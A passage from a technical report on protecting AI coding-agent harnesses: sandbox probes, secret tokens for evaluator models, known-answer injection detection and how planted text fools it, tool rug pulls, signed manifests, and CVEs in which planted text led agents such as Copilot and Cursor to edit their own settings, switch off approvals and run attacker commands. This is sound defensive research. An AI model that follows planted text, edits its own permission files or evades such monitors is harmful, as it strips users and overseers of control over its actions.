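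A hash with a protected reference value has none of these problems, and a settings file is small enough to hash every time the harness loads it. Juels and Kaliski used sentinels to avoid reading gigabytes at every check. That reason doesn't apply to permission rules, but it could apply to a very large memory store at an outside provider, where the main worry is that the provider loses or deletes entries.

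### OpenParallax's start-up probes

A sentinel can also test whether a protection works. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents OpenParallax, an open-source agent that runs the model in a sandboxed process and carries out tool calls in a separate process called the engine. If someone misconfigures the sandbox, the model's process keeps access it should not have, and this goes unnoticed in normal use.

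At each launch, before the first call to a model, the agent process therefore attempts four forbidden actions:

- writing a file to the host's file system
- reading a known file on the host
- opening a network connection to an unauthorised address
- reaching the engine through the part of the file system that describes running processes.

All four attempts should fail. If any succeeds, OpenParallax refuses to start, and it records the results in its audit log. The probes run before the model has read anything, so planted text can't influence them in that session.

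Four failed attempts show at most that the sandbox blocked those actions at that moment. They don't show whether it would block access to a different folder or address, or whether someone will loosen it later. An attempt can also fail for an unrelated reason. For example, if the laptop is offline at launch, the network probe fails with or without a sandbox. A more careful test would also try a connection that should succeed, so that the harness can distinguish a blocked network from an absent one.

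The agent process also runs the probes and reports the results itself. An attacker who replaced the program could make it report four failures whatever the actual results. Fokou excludes this attacker by assuming that nobody can modify the engine's program file, which also starts the agent process. The probes therefore mainly guard against mistakes in setting up the sandbox. They run on every launch and add almost no overhead.

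### OpenParallax's repeated token

OpenParallax has another sentinel for its evaluator, a separate model that judges proposed actions when fixed rules and classifiers are inconclusive. The evaluator sees the action's type and content but not the conversation. Because the action's content may include text written to influence the verdict, the engine adds a secret 64-character token to the evaluator's prompt and requires the evaluator to repeat it exactly. If the token is missing, the engine blocks the action.

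A missing token shows that something went wrong with the answer. The planted text may have made the evaluator abandon its instructions, or the evaluator may have miscopied the token. A correct token is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Suppose the planted text persuades the evaluator that deleting a folder is routine maintenance. The evaluator then approves the action and repeats the token as instructed, because the text gave it no reason to omit the token. Fokou expects the token to reveal text that persuades the evaluator an action is safe, but the token can reveal such text only if it also disrupts the rest of the answer.

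OpenParallax uses the same token for every evaluation and stores it in a file on disk. Rules compiled into the engine block every proposed tool call that would read or change that file. Other programs running under the same account don't go through the engine, so they can open the file unless the operating system prevents it. Fokou also acknowledges that the engine examines the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. A script written by the agent could therefore try to read the token. Generating a new random token for each evaluation would remove the need for the file.

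Fokou reports how many attacks each layer of validation blocked, but gives no separate figure for the token. Better evidence on this kind of sentinel comes from research on detecting prompt injection.

### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection tests incoming text before the agent reads it. In the example, a separate detection model would receive an instruction to repeat a random string and ignore whatever follows, then the text of a bug report. If the report is harmless, the model should return the string. If the report contains planted instructions, the model may follow those instead, and the missing string would reveal them. The method therefore relies on the detection model being susceptible to planted instructions.

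An ordinary model is not diverted easily enough by planted instructions to detect them reliably. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that plain known-answer detection flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of texts containing planted instructions. The paper's improved method, also called DataSentinel, trains the detection model to be more easily diverted.

The training alternates between attack and defence, and three rounds were enough. The attack step searches for characters that, when placed before a planted instruction, cause the detection model to return the secret even though the application's main model follows the instruction. The defence step then trains the detection model not to return the secret on those texts, but to keep returning it on clean ones.

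Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, which served both as the application's intended task and as the attacker's planted task. The tests covered nine existing attacks and 35,700 contaminated texts. DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts for any task and missed at most 7% of contaminated ones.

They also designed three attacks specifically against the detector. It missed at most 6% of these texts, except when the intended task and the planted task were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), when it missed 87%. In that case the attacker needs no new instruction, only wording that tips the judgement, and such wording doesn't stop the detection model from repeating its string.

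*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more general flaw. The detection model reads the secret string and the untrusted text in the same prompt, so an attacker who doesn't know the string can still plant an instruction that leads the model to return it. When the model does so, the text passes as clean. The main model then reads the same text without the detection instruction and carries out the attacker's task.

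The probability of missing a contaminated text is then ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₁ is the probability that the detection model ignores the planted text and returns the secret as originally told, and ε₂ is the probability that it returns the secret because it follows the planted text. Training a model to follow planted text lowers ε₁ and raises ε₂, so the training that improves DataSentinel against older attacks makes this attack easier.

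In their experiments, the planted text made DataSentinel's detection model return the secret 94% of the time on average across 500 different secrets. For six of the seven planted tasks, the detector caught between 1.3% and 12.7% of contaminated texts. It caught 53.5% when the planted task was summarisation, which Liu and colleagues had used in training. The attacks succeeded against the detector and the main model together in up to 88% of cases. The main models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The attacker needed no access to the inner workings of either model.

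Liu and colleagues had already tested planted text designed to affect the two models differently, and DataSentinel caught nearly all of it. Choudhary and colleagues tried the same general idea with different wording and got the opposite result. They argue that further training can't close the gap, because an attacker can phrase such an instruction in practically unlimited ways. They tested one trained detector, and a different one might do better against this wording. But its developers would have to show that it also withstands wordings they hadn't thought of.

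The stack canary avoids this problem because an overflow can write over the canary but can't read it, whereas planted text can get a model to read a sentinel. OpenParallax's token is exposed in the same way, since the evaluator's prompt contains both the token and the untrusted content. The detection rates don't carry over directly, because OpenParallax's evaluator wasn't trained to obey planted text and is instructed not to. Still, keeping the token's file secret doesn't protect the token from text that the evaluator reads alongside it.

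An alternative is to check the signals inside a model while it processes a text, rather than the model's answer. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with DataSentinel, reports that these signals differ when the text contains planted instructions, and uses a simple classifier to recognise the difference. This design has no secret for planted text to return, but an attacker can still search for wordings that the classifier misjudges.

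### Decoy credentials

Some attackers want to read and use agent state rather than change it. A decoy credential can help detect them. It is an access token that opens nothing and that no legitimate program uses. In the example, the supplier of the ticket system could issue one for the developer to keep in the home folder near the real token. The supplier's server then raises an alarm whenever someone tries to log in with it. A process running under the developer's account can delete the decoy but can't suppress an alarm on another machine.

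A decoy token would catch a program that collects every token it finds and tries them all. If planted text led the agent to send its tokens to an outsider, the decoy would also reveal this once the outsider tried it. But an attacker who reads the harness's configuration can see which token it really uses and avoid the decoy, and one who only wants to loosen the permission rules doesn't need a token at all.

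The agent itself may set off the alarm. If its normal login fails, it might search the home folder for other credentials and try the decoy. No outsider is involved in that case, but the developer would probably still want to know that the agent used a credential it wasn't given for the task.

### Why sentinels are still worth having

The weaknesses described above matter mostly when an attacker knows about the sentinel and works around it. Someone who spreads the same harmful skill to thousands of users, as in the marketplace campaign of February 2026, has little reason to study each user's decoys. StackGuard stopped attacks written without canaries in mind, and DataSentinel did well against attacks that predated it. A sentinel thus makes an attack take more work, even if a determined attacker can still get around it.

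Sentinels also require little computing time or money from the defender. In tests by Cowan and colleagues, canaries slowed a large program, the compiler itself, by 7%, though a small program with many function calls took up to 80% longer. Liu and colleagues trained DataSentinel in about three hours on one rented graphics card, for $0.90. Each check took 1.6 seconds, about a tenth of the time the main model needed for its task.

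Probes are useful even without an attacker. A developer may believe that a sandbox is active when nobody has configured one. A probe that tries to write outside the project folder would reveal the mistake at the first launch. Checking a hash of the settings file would not, because the file has not changed.

Programs have no reason to touch a decoy or a stack canary during normal work, so an alarm from either also deserves more attention than an ordinary report of a changed file. This advantage shrinks when the sentinel depends on a model's answer. If plain known-answer detection flags one clean text in ten, a developer whose agent reads a hundred bug reports a day could get ten false alarms a day.

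For the example agent, a protected hash or signature would guard the settings file, while sentinels would test the sandbox and watch for stolen tokens. The design of a decoy token can be public as long as an attacker can't tell which token is the decoy. Fixed probes are easier to evade, because a project writer who knows them can loosen the sandbox only for a folder that no probe tests. The harness could make evasion harder by probing different files and addresses at each launch.

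## Can hashes and signatures protect tools, skills and plug-ins?

A project's maintainers write their own settings file, so they know when it should change, but they usually don't write the agent's tools. The supplier who writes a tool's description and code can change either one after the user has approved the tool. A malicious change of this kind, called a rug pull, succeeds if the harness keeps relying on the old approval.

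Suppose the developer in the example approved the ticket server when one tool's description was "returns the text of a bug report". A month later, the server's operator adds an instruction for the model to include the project's configuration in each request. The harness receives the new text the next time it connects.

A supplier can also keep the description and change only the code. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a wallpaper tool that a user allows to reach the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, under the same name and version number, the tool also searches the Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. A check on the description would catch the ticket server's new sentence but not the wallpaper tool's new code.

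### Comparing a definition with the approved one

A harness can detect a changed definition in five steps:

1. It puts the definition into a standard form.
2. It computes a hash of that form and, if the supplier signs its definitions, verifies the signature.
3. When the user approves the tool, it stores the hash together with the identity of the server.
4. Each time it loads the definition, and again before a call if the definition may have changed in the meantime, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one.
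5. If the two differ, it withholds the tool from the model, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

Sorting a tool definition's fields and fixing its spacing before hashing prevents false alarms. MCP sends definitions as JSON, a text format in which the order of named fields and the spacing between them carry no meaning. After a restart, a server might send the same definition with its fields in another order, and a hash of the raw text would no longer match. However, the harness must not discard anything that the model will read. If it removed invisible characters before hashing and then passed the original text to the model, an attacker could hide instructions in those characters. A simple safeguard is to give the model exactly the text that the harness hashed.

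The hash also has to cover the names and descriptions of the parameters, since they are also part of the model's input. It has to cover the full list of tools too, because a supplier could otherwise leave the approved tools unchanged and add a new one whose description contains instructions for using the others.

The stored hash is the main defence against a rug pull, because the supplier has its own private key and can sign an altered definition as easily as the original. The signature protects against other people, such as someone who intercepts the connection or runs a server that imitates the supplier's. It also lets the harness show the user whether a change came from the supplier.

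The harness should compare hashes before the model reads a tool's definition, because the description can influence the model as soon as it enters the input, even if the agent never calls the tool. If the hashes differ, the user has to decide whether to approve the change. A supplier that rewords its descriptions every week would trigger an approval request every week, and users may start approving changes without reading them. Showing only the changed words would help. If the harness runs unattended, it should refuse the changed tool because no user is there to approve it.

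### What MCP requires

The version of MCP dated 26 March 2025 does not require these steps. In their analysis of that version, Bhatt and colleagues say that a server returns the names, descriptions and formats of its tools without any way for the client to verify their origin or integrity. A server can notify clients that its list of tools has changed, but a dishonest operator can omit the notice. In 2026, Shen and colleagues still listed missing integrity verification among MCP's threats. MCP has had newer versions since the one Bhatt and colleagues examined, so their analysis does not establish what the latest version requires.

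A harness can store and compare hashes without support from the protocol, because it already receives every definition in full. Signatures need wider agreement, because suppliers have to produce them in a common format and harnesses need a trustworthy way to obtain the suppliers' public keys.

### ETDI's signed versions

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues propose as an extension of MCP, supplies such a format. The supplier signs the whole definition, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The harness rejects a definition with an invalid signature. If the version number matches the approved one but the hash differs, the harness reports tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again. It also asks again when the version number is higher. In a variant that uses OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, an identity provider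 issues tokens that are each tied to one tool and version, and can revoke them if someone compromises the supplier.

ETDI is less clear about older versions of a tool. The procedure it outlines logs a warning when a server presents an older version, and leaves it to policy whether to allow, warn or block. As written, the procedure then stores the older version as the approved one without asking the user, so a developer who followed it literally would let an attacker replay an old definition.

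The signed definition can also include a hash of the tool's interface contract, which formally specifies the requests that the supplier's service accepts. The hash reveals a change to the interface even if the tool's description stays the same. It wouldn't reveal the new behaviour of the wallpaper tool, which can search the Documents folder without accepting any new kind of request. ETDI requires a new version for any change in functionality, but the harness can't detect when a dishonest supplier ignores that rule.

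Bhatt and colleagues therefore suggest adding a policy engine, a separate program that permits or denies each action a tool attempts. The engine could stop the wallpaper tool if it checked every attempt to open a file. They provide code to show that the design is feasible but report no experiments, so the paper doesn't show how often users would face new prompts or how carefully they would read them.

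### SafeHarness's keyed hashes and expiring tokens

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that includes a check on tool descriptions. When SafeHarness registers a tool, it computes a keyed hash of the tool's description. It recomputes the hash at each call and blocks the call if the hash has changed. At the start of a session, it also issues a signed token for each permitted tool. In the experiments, a token expired after ten minutes and allowed at most 50 calls. The tokens limit how long and how often an agent can use a tool, but they don't detect whether the tool has been altered.

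The design assumes an attacker who can change tool descriptions but not the model or the harness's code. The supplier of a remote server fits this description, but a process running under the developer's account may not.

In the published procedure, SafeHarness also verifies the keyed hash late, when the model requests a call and has already read the tool's description. An altered description of one tool could therefore lead the model to misuse a second tool whose description is intact. The keyed hash would not stop the second call, though other layers of SafeHarness, such as its rule engine and judge model, might.

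Lin and colleagues tested the complete SafeHarness system on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, with simulated tools, three harness designs and two modes of the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Compared with an unprotected harness, SafeHarness reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% and attack success by about 42% on average. The attack success figure is an average across five kinds of attack, most of which do not involve tool descriptions.

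| Harness design | Standard mode, unprotected | Standard mode, SafeHarness | Reasoning mode, unprotected | Reasoning mode, SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.0% | 27.5% | 54.0% | 36.5% |
| Agent with a critic | 37.0% | 15.5% | 41.5% | 24.5% |
| Agent with a memory of learned skills | 52.5% | 29.5% | 54.5% | 30.5% |

SafeHarness lowered the share of tampering attacks that succeeded from 48% to 27%, averaged over the six combinations. The remaining 27% is surprising at first, because a keyed hash should expose every altered description.

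Much of SafeHarness's improvement under tool tampering appears to come from blocking unsafe actions that the agents would have taken without an attack. Many of the benchmark's tasks are dangerous in themselves, and in 63% of them the right response is to refuse. With SafeHarness, agents behaved unsafely in about 33% of the runs without an attack and 32% of those with tool tampering. Without protection, the figures were 47% and 54%. Tampering thus added about seven percentage points for unprotected agents, and SafeHarness removed that increase.

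These figures don't measure the effect of the keyed hash alone, because all of SafeHarness's layers were active and the tampering attack also added a misleading hint about file paths to the task itself, which the hash doesn't cover. A run with only the hash check switched off would show how much it contributes. The protection also reduced the share of tasks that received a meaningful response under this attack, from 77% to 61% for the agent with a critic in standard mode.

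### Certificates for a whole set of skills

ETDI and SafeHarness verify tools one by one, so a newly added tool doesn't make any existing check fail. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) instead ties an agent's credentials to its complete set of skills. A person or organisation issues the agent a certificate that names its model and contains a hash of its skill manifest, which lists the identifier, version, content hash and permissions of every skill.

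When the agent asks to use a credential, such as the token for the ticket system, a verifier hashes the agent's current manifest and refuses access unless the result matches the hash in the certificate. It also checks the signatures on the chain of certificates, the agent's permitted level of risk and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. If an agent certified for writing code and running unit tests acquires a web browser, it loses access to its credentials until someone issues a new certificate, even though its earlier tools are unchanged. The manifest excludes new messages and memories, so ordinary work doesn't invalidate the certificate.

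Verification took 97 microseconds in the basic version, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. Zhou also tested groups of 5 to 20 agents and reports that the framework detected seven attack scenarios without a false alarm. The scenarios tested the framework's checks on models and interaction records as well as on skills.

The verifier's procedure takes the current list of skills as input, so its result is reliable only if that list is accurate. A compromised agent could present the certified list while running something else. A component that the agent can't alter therefore has to compile the list from the tools actually installed.

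### Signed manifests and The Update Framework

Software distributors have dealt with similar problems for years. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for delivering updates safely, with particular emphasis on protecting against old versions. The publisher signs a manifest listing the version, hash and length of each release, and another signed record with a short expiry date identifies the current manifest. The client stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. It also rejects expired records, so an attacker can't keep it on an outdated release undetected by blocking the connection.

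The same design can protect a skill. The skill's manifest has to cover every file in its folder, because the agent may open a script or a page of instructions long after installation. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) uses TUF-style metadata for MCP tools. The paper's harness stores the publisher's public key and verifies each new release before unpacking it.

Rejecting older versions doesn't prevent a rug pull. If a supplier turns hostile and releases a malicious version 8, a harness that always installs the supplier's newest genuine release will install it. Checking against a stored hash of version 7 would block version 8, but it would also leave in place any flaw in version 7 that the supplier has since fixed. A harness can combine the two rules and install a release only if the supplier still offers it as current and a reviewer has approved its hash. The developer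 then has to wait for a review before receiving an urgent fix.

| Design | What the check covers | Reference value | Response to a change | Older versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | One tool's definition, with an optional hash of its interface contract | Version and hash that the harness stored at approval | Asks the user again | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to policy |
| SafeHarness | One tool's description | Keyed hash from the tool's registration | Blocks the call | An old description passes if the attacker also restores its keyed hash and the key is the same |
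| Certificate for a set of skills | All skills, with their versions and permissions | Hash in a certificate that the issuer signed | Refuses credentials until the issuer signs a new certificate | An old set passes with its old certificate until that expires or the issuer revokes it |
| Signed manifest in the style of TUF | Every file in a release | Signed metadata, which the harness verifies with the publisher's key | Accepts a newer signed release | Rejects them |

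### Plugin4Shell: four agents that did not check what they received

Each of these designs depends on the harness comparing the reference value with the data it loads. In September 2026, the security company AIR reported that four widely used coding agents had skipped this comparison when installing plug-ins: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

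Marketplaces for these agents protect users by pinning each plug-in to a reviewed version. A reviewer examines the plug-in's code at one commit, a snapshot in the version-control program git. The marketplace then records that commit's hash, and the agent is supposed to install exactly that snapshot. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* calls pinning the industry's answer to the rug pull.

The agents asked git for the pinned commit but did not check that they had received it. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains how they could receive a different one. Git lets a branch, a named line of development, have almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash. If a branch and a commit match the same request, git prefers the branch. Someone who controls a plug-in's repository could use this to make an agent install other code and report that it had installed the pinned commit. Claude Code, Codex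 and Copilot shared this flaw. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a later step could replace it with something else.

The attack worked without breaking the hash function, deceiving the reviewer (who had looked at the correct code) or requiring the user to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default, and the flawed step ran again whenever the marketplace moved the pin to a newer commit. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that the swap could therefore reach plug-ins installed long before. The harmful code would then run with all of the user's access.

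An attacker could get control of a repository by publishing a useful plug-in and changing it later, or by taking over someone else's repository. AIR cites its own earlier research as evidence that both are practical. A skill it built as a demonstration spread to more than 26,000 agents, and AIR reports takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills in use, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. The flaw doesn't depend on them, and Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed it.

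AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working demonstrations against all four agents and told the companies in June. According to Constantin, the fix needs only one line of code. After fetching the files, the agent checks which commit is in the folder and stops unless it is the pinned one. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and won't fix it, so existing installations stay vulnerable. It advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't use this pinning system.

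Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub says its platform already prevents anyone from creating branches or tags that imitate commit hashes. The researchers reply that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. Bitbucket and any self-hosted git server allow such names.

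Both sides agree that Copilot users are protected from the branch-name attack only if all their plug-ins come from GitHub. A marketplace could accept only plug-ins from hosts that block such names, but AIR objects that this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support. The researchers have the stronger case on design, because relying on GitHub's rule makes Copilot's check depend on how each host's server behaves. If Copilot compared the commit itself, it would detect the swap on any host.

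### A correctly signed tool that leaks data

A harness that makes every comparison correctly can still install harmful code. The code may have been in the release from the start, or the supplier may have signed it and the reviewer missed it. In the XZ backdoor of 2024, for example, a trusted maintainer hid malicious code in official releases of a compression library.

Aun and colleagues built such tools to see which defences would stop them. One tool correctly reads text from images by sending each image to an outside text-recognition service, which the user's policy allows it to contact. A hidden routine also keeps data from earlier calls. If the agent gives the tool a salary sheet and later an invoice, the tool is allowed to send the invoice to the service, but it adds the salary sheet to the same request. The signature is valid because the publisher signed the hidden routine along with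 the rest of the tool.

The tests placed recognisable markers in confidential data and recorded whether any reached a destination not cleared to see it. The tool that kept earlier data disclosed some of it in all three trials under each of three defences:

- signature verification with a stored publisher key
- a sandbox combined with labels that track where data may go
- MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and network addresses a tool can reach.

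MCPGuard-Dynamic was working as intended in the same runs, where it blocked every attempt to send data to an address outside the approved list. But it doesn't inspect the contents of permitted requests, so it didn't stop the tool that leaked data to an approved address. Aun and colleagues then generated 91 variants of the attack. A list of approved addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that sent it to an approved address.

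Their own defence, germline execution, restricts what the tool can see. It starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, it makes temporary copies of that process and gives each copy only the data that the recipient of its output may see. If the agent submits an invoice together with a salary sheet, one copy receives only the invoice, and only that copy's request goes to the outside service. A second copy receives both documents and returns its result to the agent, but the harness never delivers its requests to the service. Both copies end with the call, so a routine hidden in the tool can't keep the salary sheet for later.

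In 153 attack runs, Aun and colleagues detected no unauthorised disclosure under germline execution. Under the other defences they tested, and under a weakened version of their own, between 5.9% and 74.5% of runs leaked data. A language model agent completed all seven of its tasks. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool each time.

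The direct comparison with MCPGuard-Dynamic covers less than these totals. It used three trials for each case, and only the tool that kept earlier data ran in a comparable form under every defence. A second tool, which added files that the current call didn't need, leaked data under MCPGuard-Dynamic, but its hidden routine was inactive in the comparison's germline runs. Only a separate series tested germline execution against that attack.

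Aun and colleagues also prove that what a destination receives doesn't depend on data it isn't cleared to receive. The proof assumes that the copies are properly isolated and the starting process is free of user data, and it doesn't cover information leaked through the timing of requests. It also assumes correct labels, so someone has to decide which data each destination may receive. A personnel department may already classify its documents that way, but few developers label the files in a code project. The method addresses only disclosure, so a signed tool could still return a false result or send a harmful command to a permitted destination.

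### Code on someone else's server

The harness can hash a skill's scripts because they are on the laptop. It can't hash the ticket server's code, which runs on the supplier's machines. The supplier could change that code to keep a copy of every bug report, or to alter the reports it returns, and still send the same tool definitions, so the stored hash would match and the signature would be valid.

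More elaborate definitions don't close this gap. For open-source tools, Zhou puts a hash of the source code in the manifest, but for closed-source tools the hash covers only the name, the version and a description of the interface. ETDI's hash of the interface contract covers which requests a service accepts but not what it does with them. If the supplier published its code with a signature, the developer would still need evidence that the server was running that code. Some processors can provide this evidence by signing a measurement of the program they have loaded, but the developer also has to know that the measured program is harmless.

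The developer could instead run the ticket server's program on the laptop, if the supplier allows it. The harness could then check the program's hash before starting it, so the supplier couldn't change it unnoticed. But the supplier's code would then have the same access as any other process running under that account, so it would need a sandbox. If the server stays remote, the developer can limit the damage by controlling what the agent sends to it. Germline execution applies the same principle to remote tools. It can't make copies of a program on another machine, but it can withhold data that the server isn't cleared to receive, and it treats each reply as if it might contain anything the server was ever allowed to receive.

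## Can checks protect settings files and stored approvals?

A harness can check every byte of the settings and approval files on the developer's laptop, which it can't do for code that runs on a supplier's server. Even so, researchers have found many ways to use these local files to get past the user's approval. In most cases the harness either didn't check the file or accepted an approval from someone who had no right to give it, and the attacks rarely had to defeat a hash or a signature.

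### An agent that could switch off its own approvals

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, could create and change files in the project folder without asking the user, and it saved its edits to disk before the user could review them. Copilot asked before running a command, but a setting that VS Code read from a file in the project folder could turn off all of Copilot's confirmations, including those for commands.

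Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security blog, shows how an attacker could combine the two. Text planted in a source file, a web page or a tool's reply led the agent to add the setting to the file. The change took effect at once, and the agent ran the attacker's command without asking the user. The setting was experimental, but the standard version of VS Code included it, and the attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025, said it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates.

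Copilot applied both of its rules as designed. The mistake was storing the rule about commands in a file that the rule about edits allowed Copilot to change, so permission to edit files amounted to permission to run any command. A plain hash in the same folder would not have helped.

Embrace The Red also points out that developers often use several agents in one project. One agent can then add a server or an allowed command to another agent's configuration. A vendor can stop its agent from editing that agent's own settings, but it can't list the settings files of every other product. A harness that checks its own files each time it loads them avoids this problem, because the check works no matter which agent made the change.

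More than a year later, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three coding agents could write to their own project and user settings in *Ring-0 by Default*. They ran each agent in a container in three modes. The default mode has the most restrictions, the edits mode accepts file changes without asking, and the bypass mode skips approvals. The table shows where an agent succeeded.

| Agent | Default mode | Edits mode | Bypass mode |
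|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | No | No | Yes |
| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | No | Yes | Yes |

In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows what the harness itself blocks. In others, a real model chose the actions, and all five runs of each combination gave the same result. Li and colleagues note that five successes out of five are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%.

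The experiment shows that an agent can write the file, but not whether the harness then applies the change. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads permissions and hooks when their files change, which partly answers the question for that harness. An agent in bypass mode gains little from the edit during that session, because it already works without approvals. The edit becomes dangerous if the loosened rules are still in the file when the developer returns to a stricter mode.

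Gemini CLI's edits mode resembles the Copilot case more closely. A user who chooses it expects to approve commands but not edits, and a change to the agent's own settings counts as an ordinary edit.

### Approval for editing a file but not for creating it

Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, protected its settings by requiring approval before the agent edited any file whose name began with a dot, as the names of settings files often do. But before version 1.3.9, the agent could create such a file without approval. If a project had no settings file, planted text could therefore make the agent create one and run code on the user's machine, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

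Cursor's list of tool servers had the same gap. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* reports that the agent could create the list without approval (CVE-2025-54135). The security company Aim Labs, which found the flaw, says that Cursor saved a suggested change and started the new server before the user could accept or reject it. Any tool server that passes on outside content, such as the ticket server in the example, could deliver the planted text. In April 2026, the news site Forkast reports, the security company OX Security disclosed that planted text could also change the server settings of Windsurf, a rival editor, and register a malicious server automatically.

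An integrity check catches this only if, like Tripwire, it also counts an added file as a change.

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common such gaps were that year. It examined eight coding agents by intercepting their messages to the model and studying or reverse-engineering their code, and found 15 security issues. By combining these issues, the team could run arbitrary commands in five agents and extract data from anywhere on the machine in four, under default settings and without the user's approval. All eight agents also read standing instructions from files in the project folder, and seven added them to the model's input without telling the user.

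These counts cover flaws in file tools, command tools and approvals together, so they are not a failure rate for settings files. Lee and colleagues withheld the products' names because the vendors were still working on repairs, so readers cannot tell which of the eight are safer today.

### An approval that survived a change of command

An attacker can also exploit a stored approval without planting text for the model to read. The harness starts a tool server on the laptop by running a command from the project's server list. In 2025, Cursor asked the user to approve each server but tied the approval to the server's name. Someone who could write to the project could wait for the approval and then put a different command under the same name, which Cursor would run without asking again (CVE-2025-54136). Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Cursor released a fix 13 days after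 Check Point Research disclosed the flaw.

Claude Code worked in a similar way. In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt examined versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63 and found that the harness stored an approval as the server's name in a list. The approval prompt showed the command and its arguments, but the harness did not store them and compared only the name at later launches. The prompt did not show the environment variables, network address or connection type. Anthropic closed the report without a fix, reasoning that a user who trusts a project also trusts its files to remain sound.

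In August 2026, Kev Breen of the cybersecurity training company Immersive Labs described a case in which even the server's name was new (*Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, 2026). The maintainer of an open-source project trusted the project's folder months ago. A stranger now offers a bug fix on a separate branch, and the maintainer switches to that branch and opens Claude Code to review the fix. The branch contains a server list with one ordinary-looking entry. Claude Code runs the entry's command to find out which tools the server offers, and the command gives the stranger control of the maintainer's account. This happens before the maintainer types anything into Claude Code, and it works even if the maintainer isn't logged in.

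Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". It explained that trust in a folder covers the project's configuration and whatever the user later checks out into the folder, including other branches. Malicious changes to a project that the user has already trusted are outside the trust prompt's threat model. Anthropic compared this to VS Code's Workspace Trust, which doesn't ask again after new content arrives.

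Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had reported the general problem to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. All three declined to treat it as a vulnerability in their tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Mindgard says that OpenAI worried about approval fatigue, especially if several tools each ask about the same change. Mindgard answers that a project's server list and hooks often stay the same for months, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. It gives no measurements, but the example project's maintainers change the settings a few times a year, which fits the claim.

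The comparison with VS Code supports both sides. VS Code trusts a folder once, as Anthropic says. But according to the documentation Mindgard quotes, it also requires users to confirm a tool server when they add it or change its configuration. Microsoft therefore treats a server's start command as needing its own approval, even in a trusted folder.

Anthropic's position is reasonable for people who can already add code to the project. In the example, they can run code by changing a test, so they don't need the server list. The position is much weaker for Breen's maintainer, who opened the branch to find out whether its code was safe to run. No one on the project had accepted the stranger's change, but Claude Code ran part of it before anyone could read it.

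### A machine-wide folder that any user could write to

Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Claude Code can load settings that apply to everyone on a computer. On Windows, they read these from subfolders of ProgramData, a shared folder in which any user may create new subfolders. The installers didn't create the agents' subfolders, so an ordinary user could make one and put a settings file in it. In *CVE-2026-35603*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) added a hook or similar start-up command to such a file, and the command ran under the account of whoever next used the agent. If that person was an administrator, the attacker gained administrator rights.

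This attacker needs only another account on the same computer, one with no access to the developer's files. In the example, all four attackers who can do more than place text start with more access than this. The settings folder gave this attacker access to the developer's files because the harness treated a file's location as proof that an administrator had written it.

Anthropic moved Claude Code's machine-wide settings to the write-protected Program Files folder and warned business customers beforehand, because existing installations had to change. Kalendarov and colleagues retested the fix and confirmed that it worked. When they published in June 2026, Cursor had not formally replied after five months, and OpenAI had reproduced the flaw but had not committed to fixing it. Google said it would update its documentation. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the planted file could also turn off the sandbox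 and all approvals.

Until a vendor fixes the flaw, an administrator can create the missing folder and restrict who can write to it. A harness could also check who owns the file before loading it. A hash comparison would add little, because a newly planted file has no approved version to compare it with.

Belt describes a similar weakness on Linux. Claude Code looked for server lists in the current folder and every folder above it, without checking who owned them. If a developer worked inside the computer's shared temporary folder, another user could place a list there.

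### A project that approved its own servers

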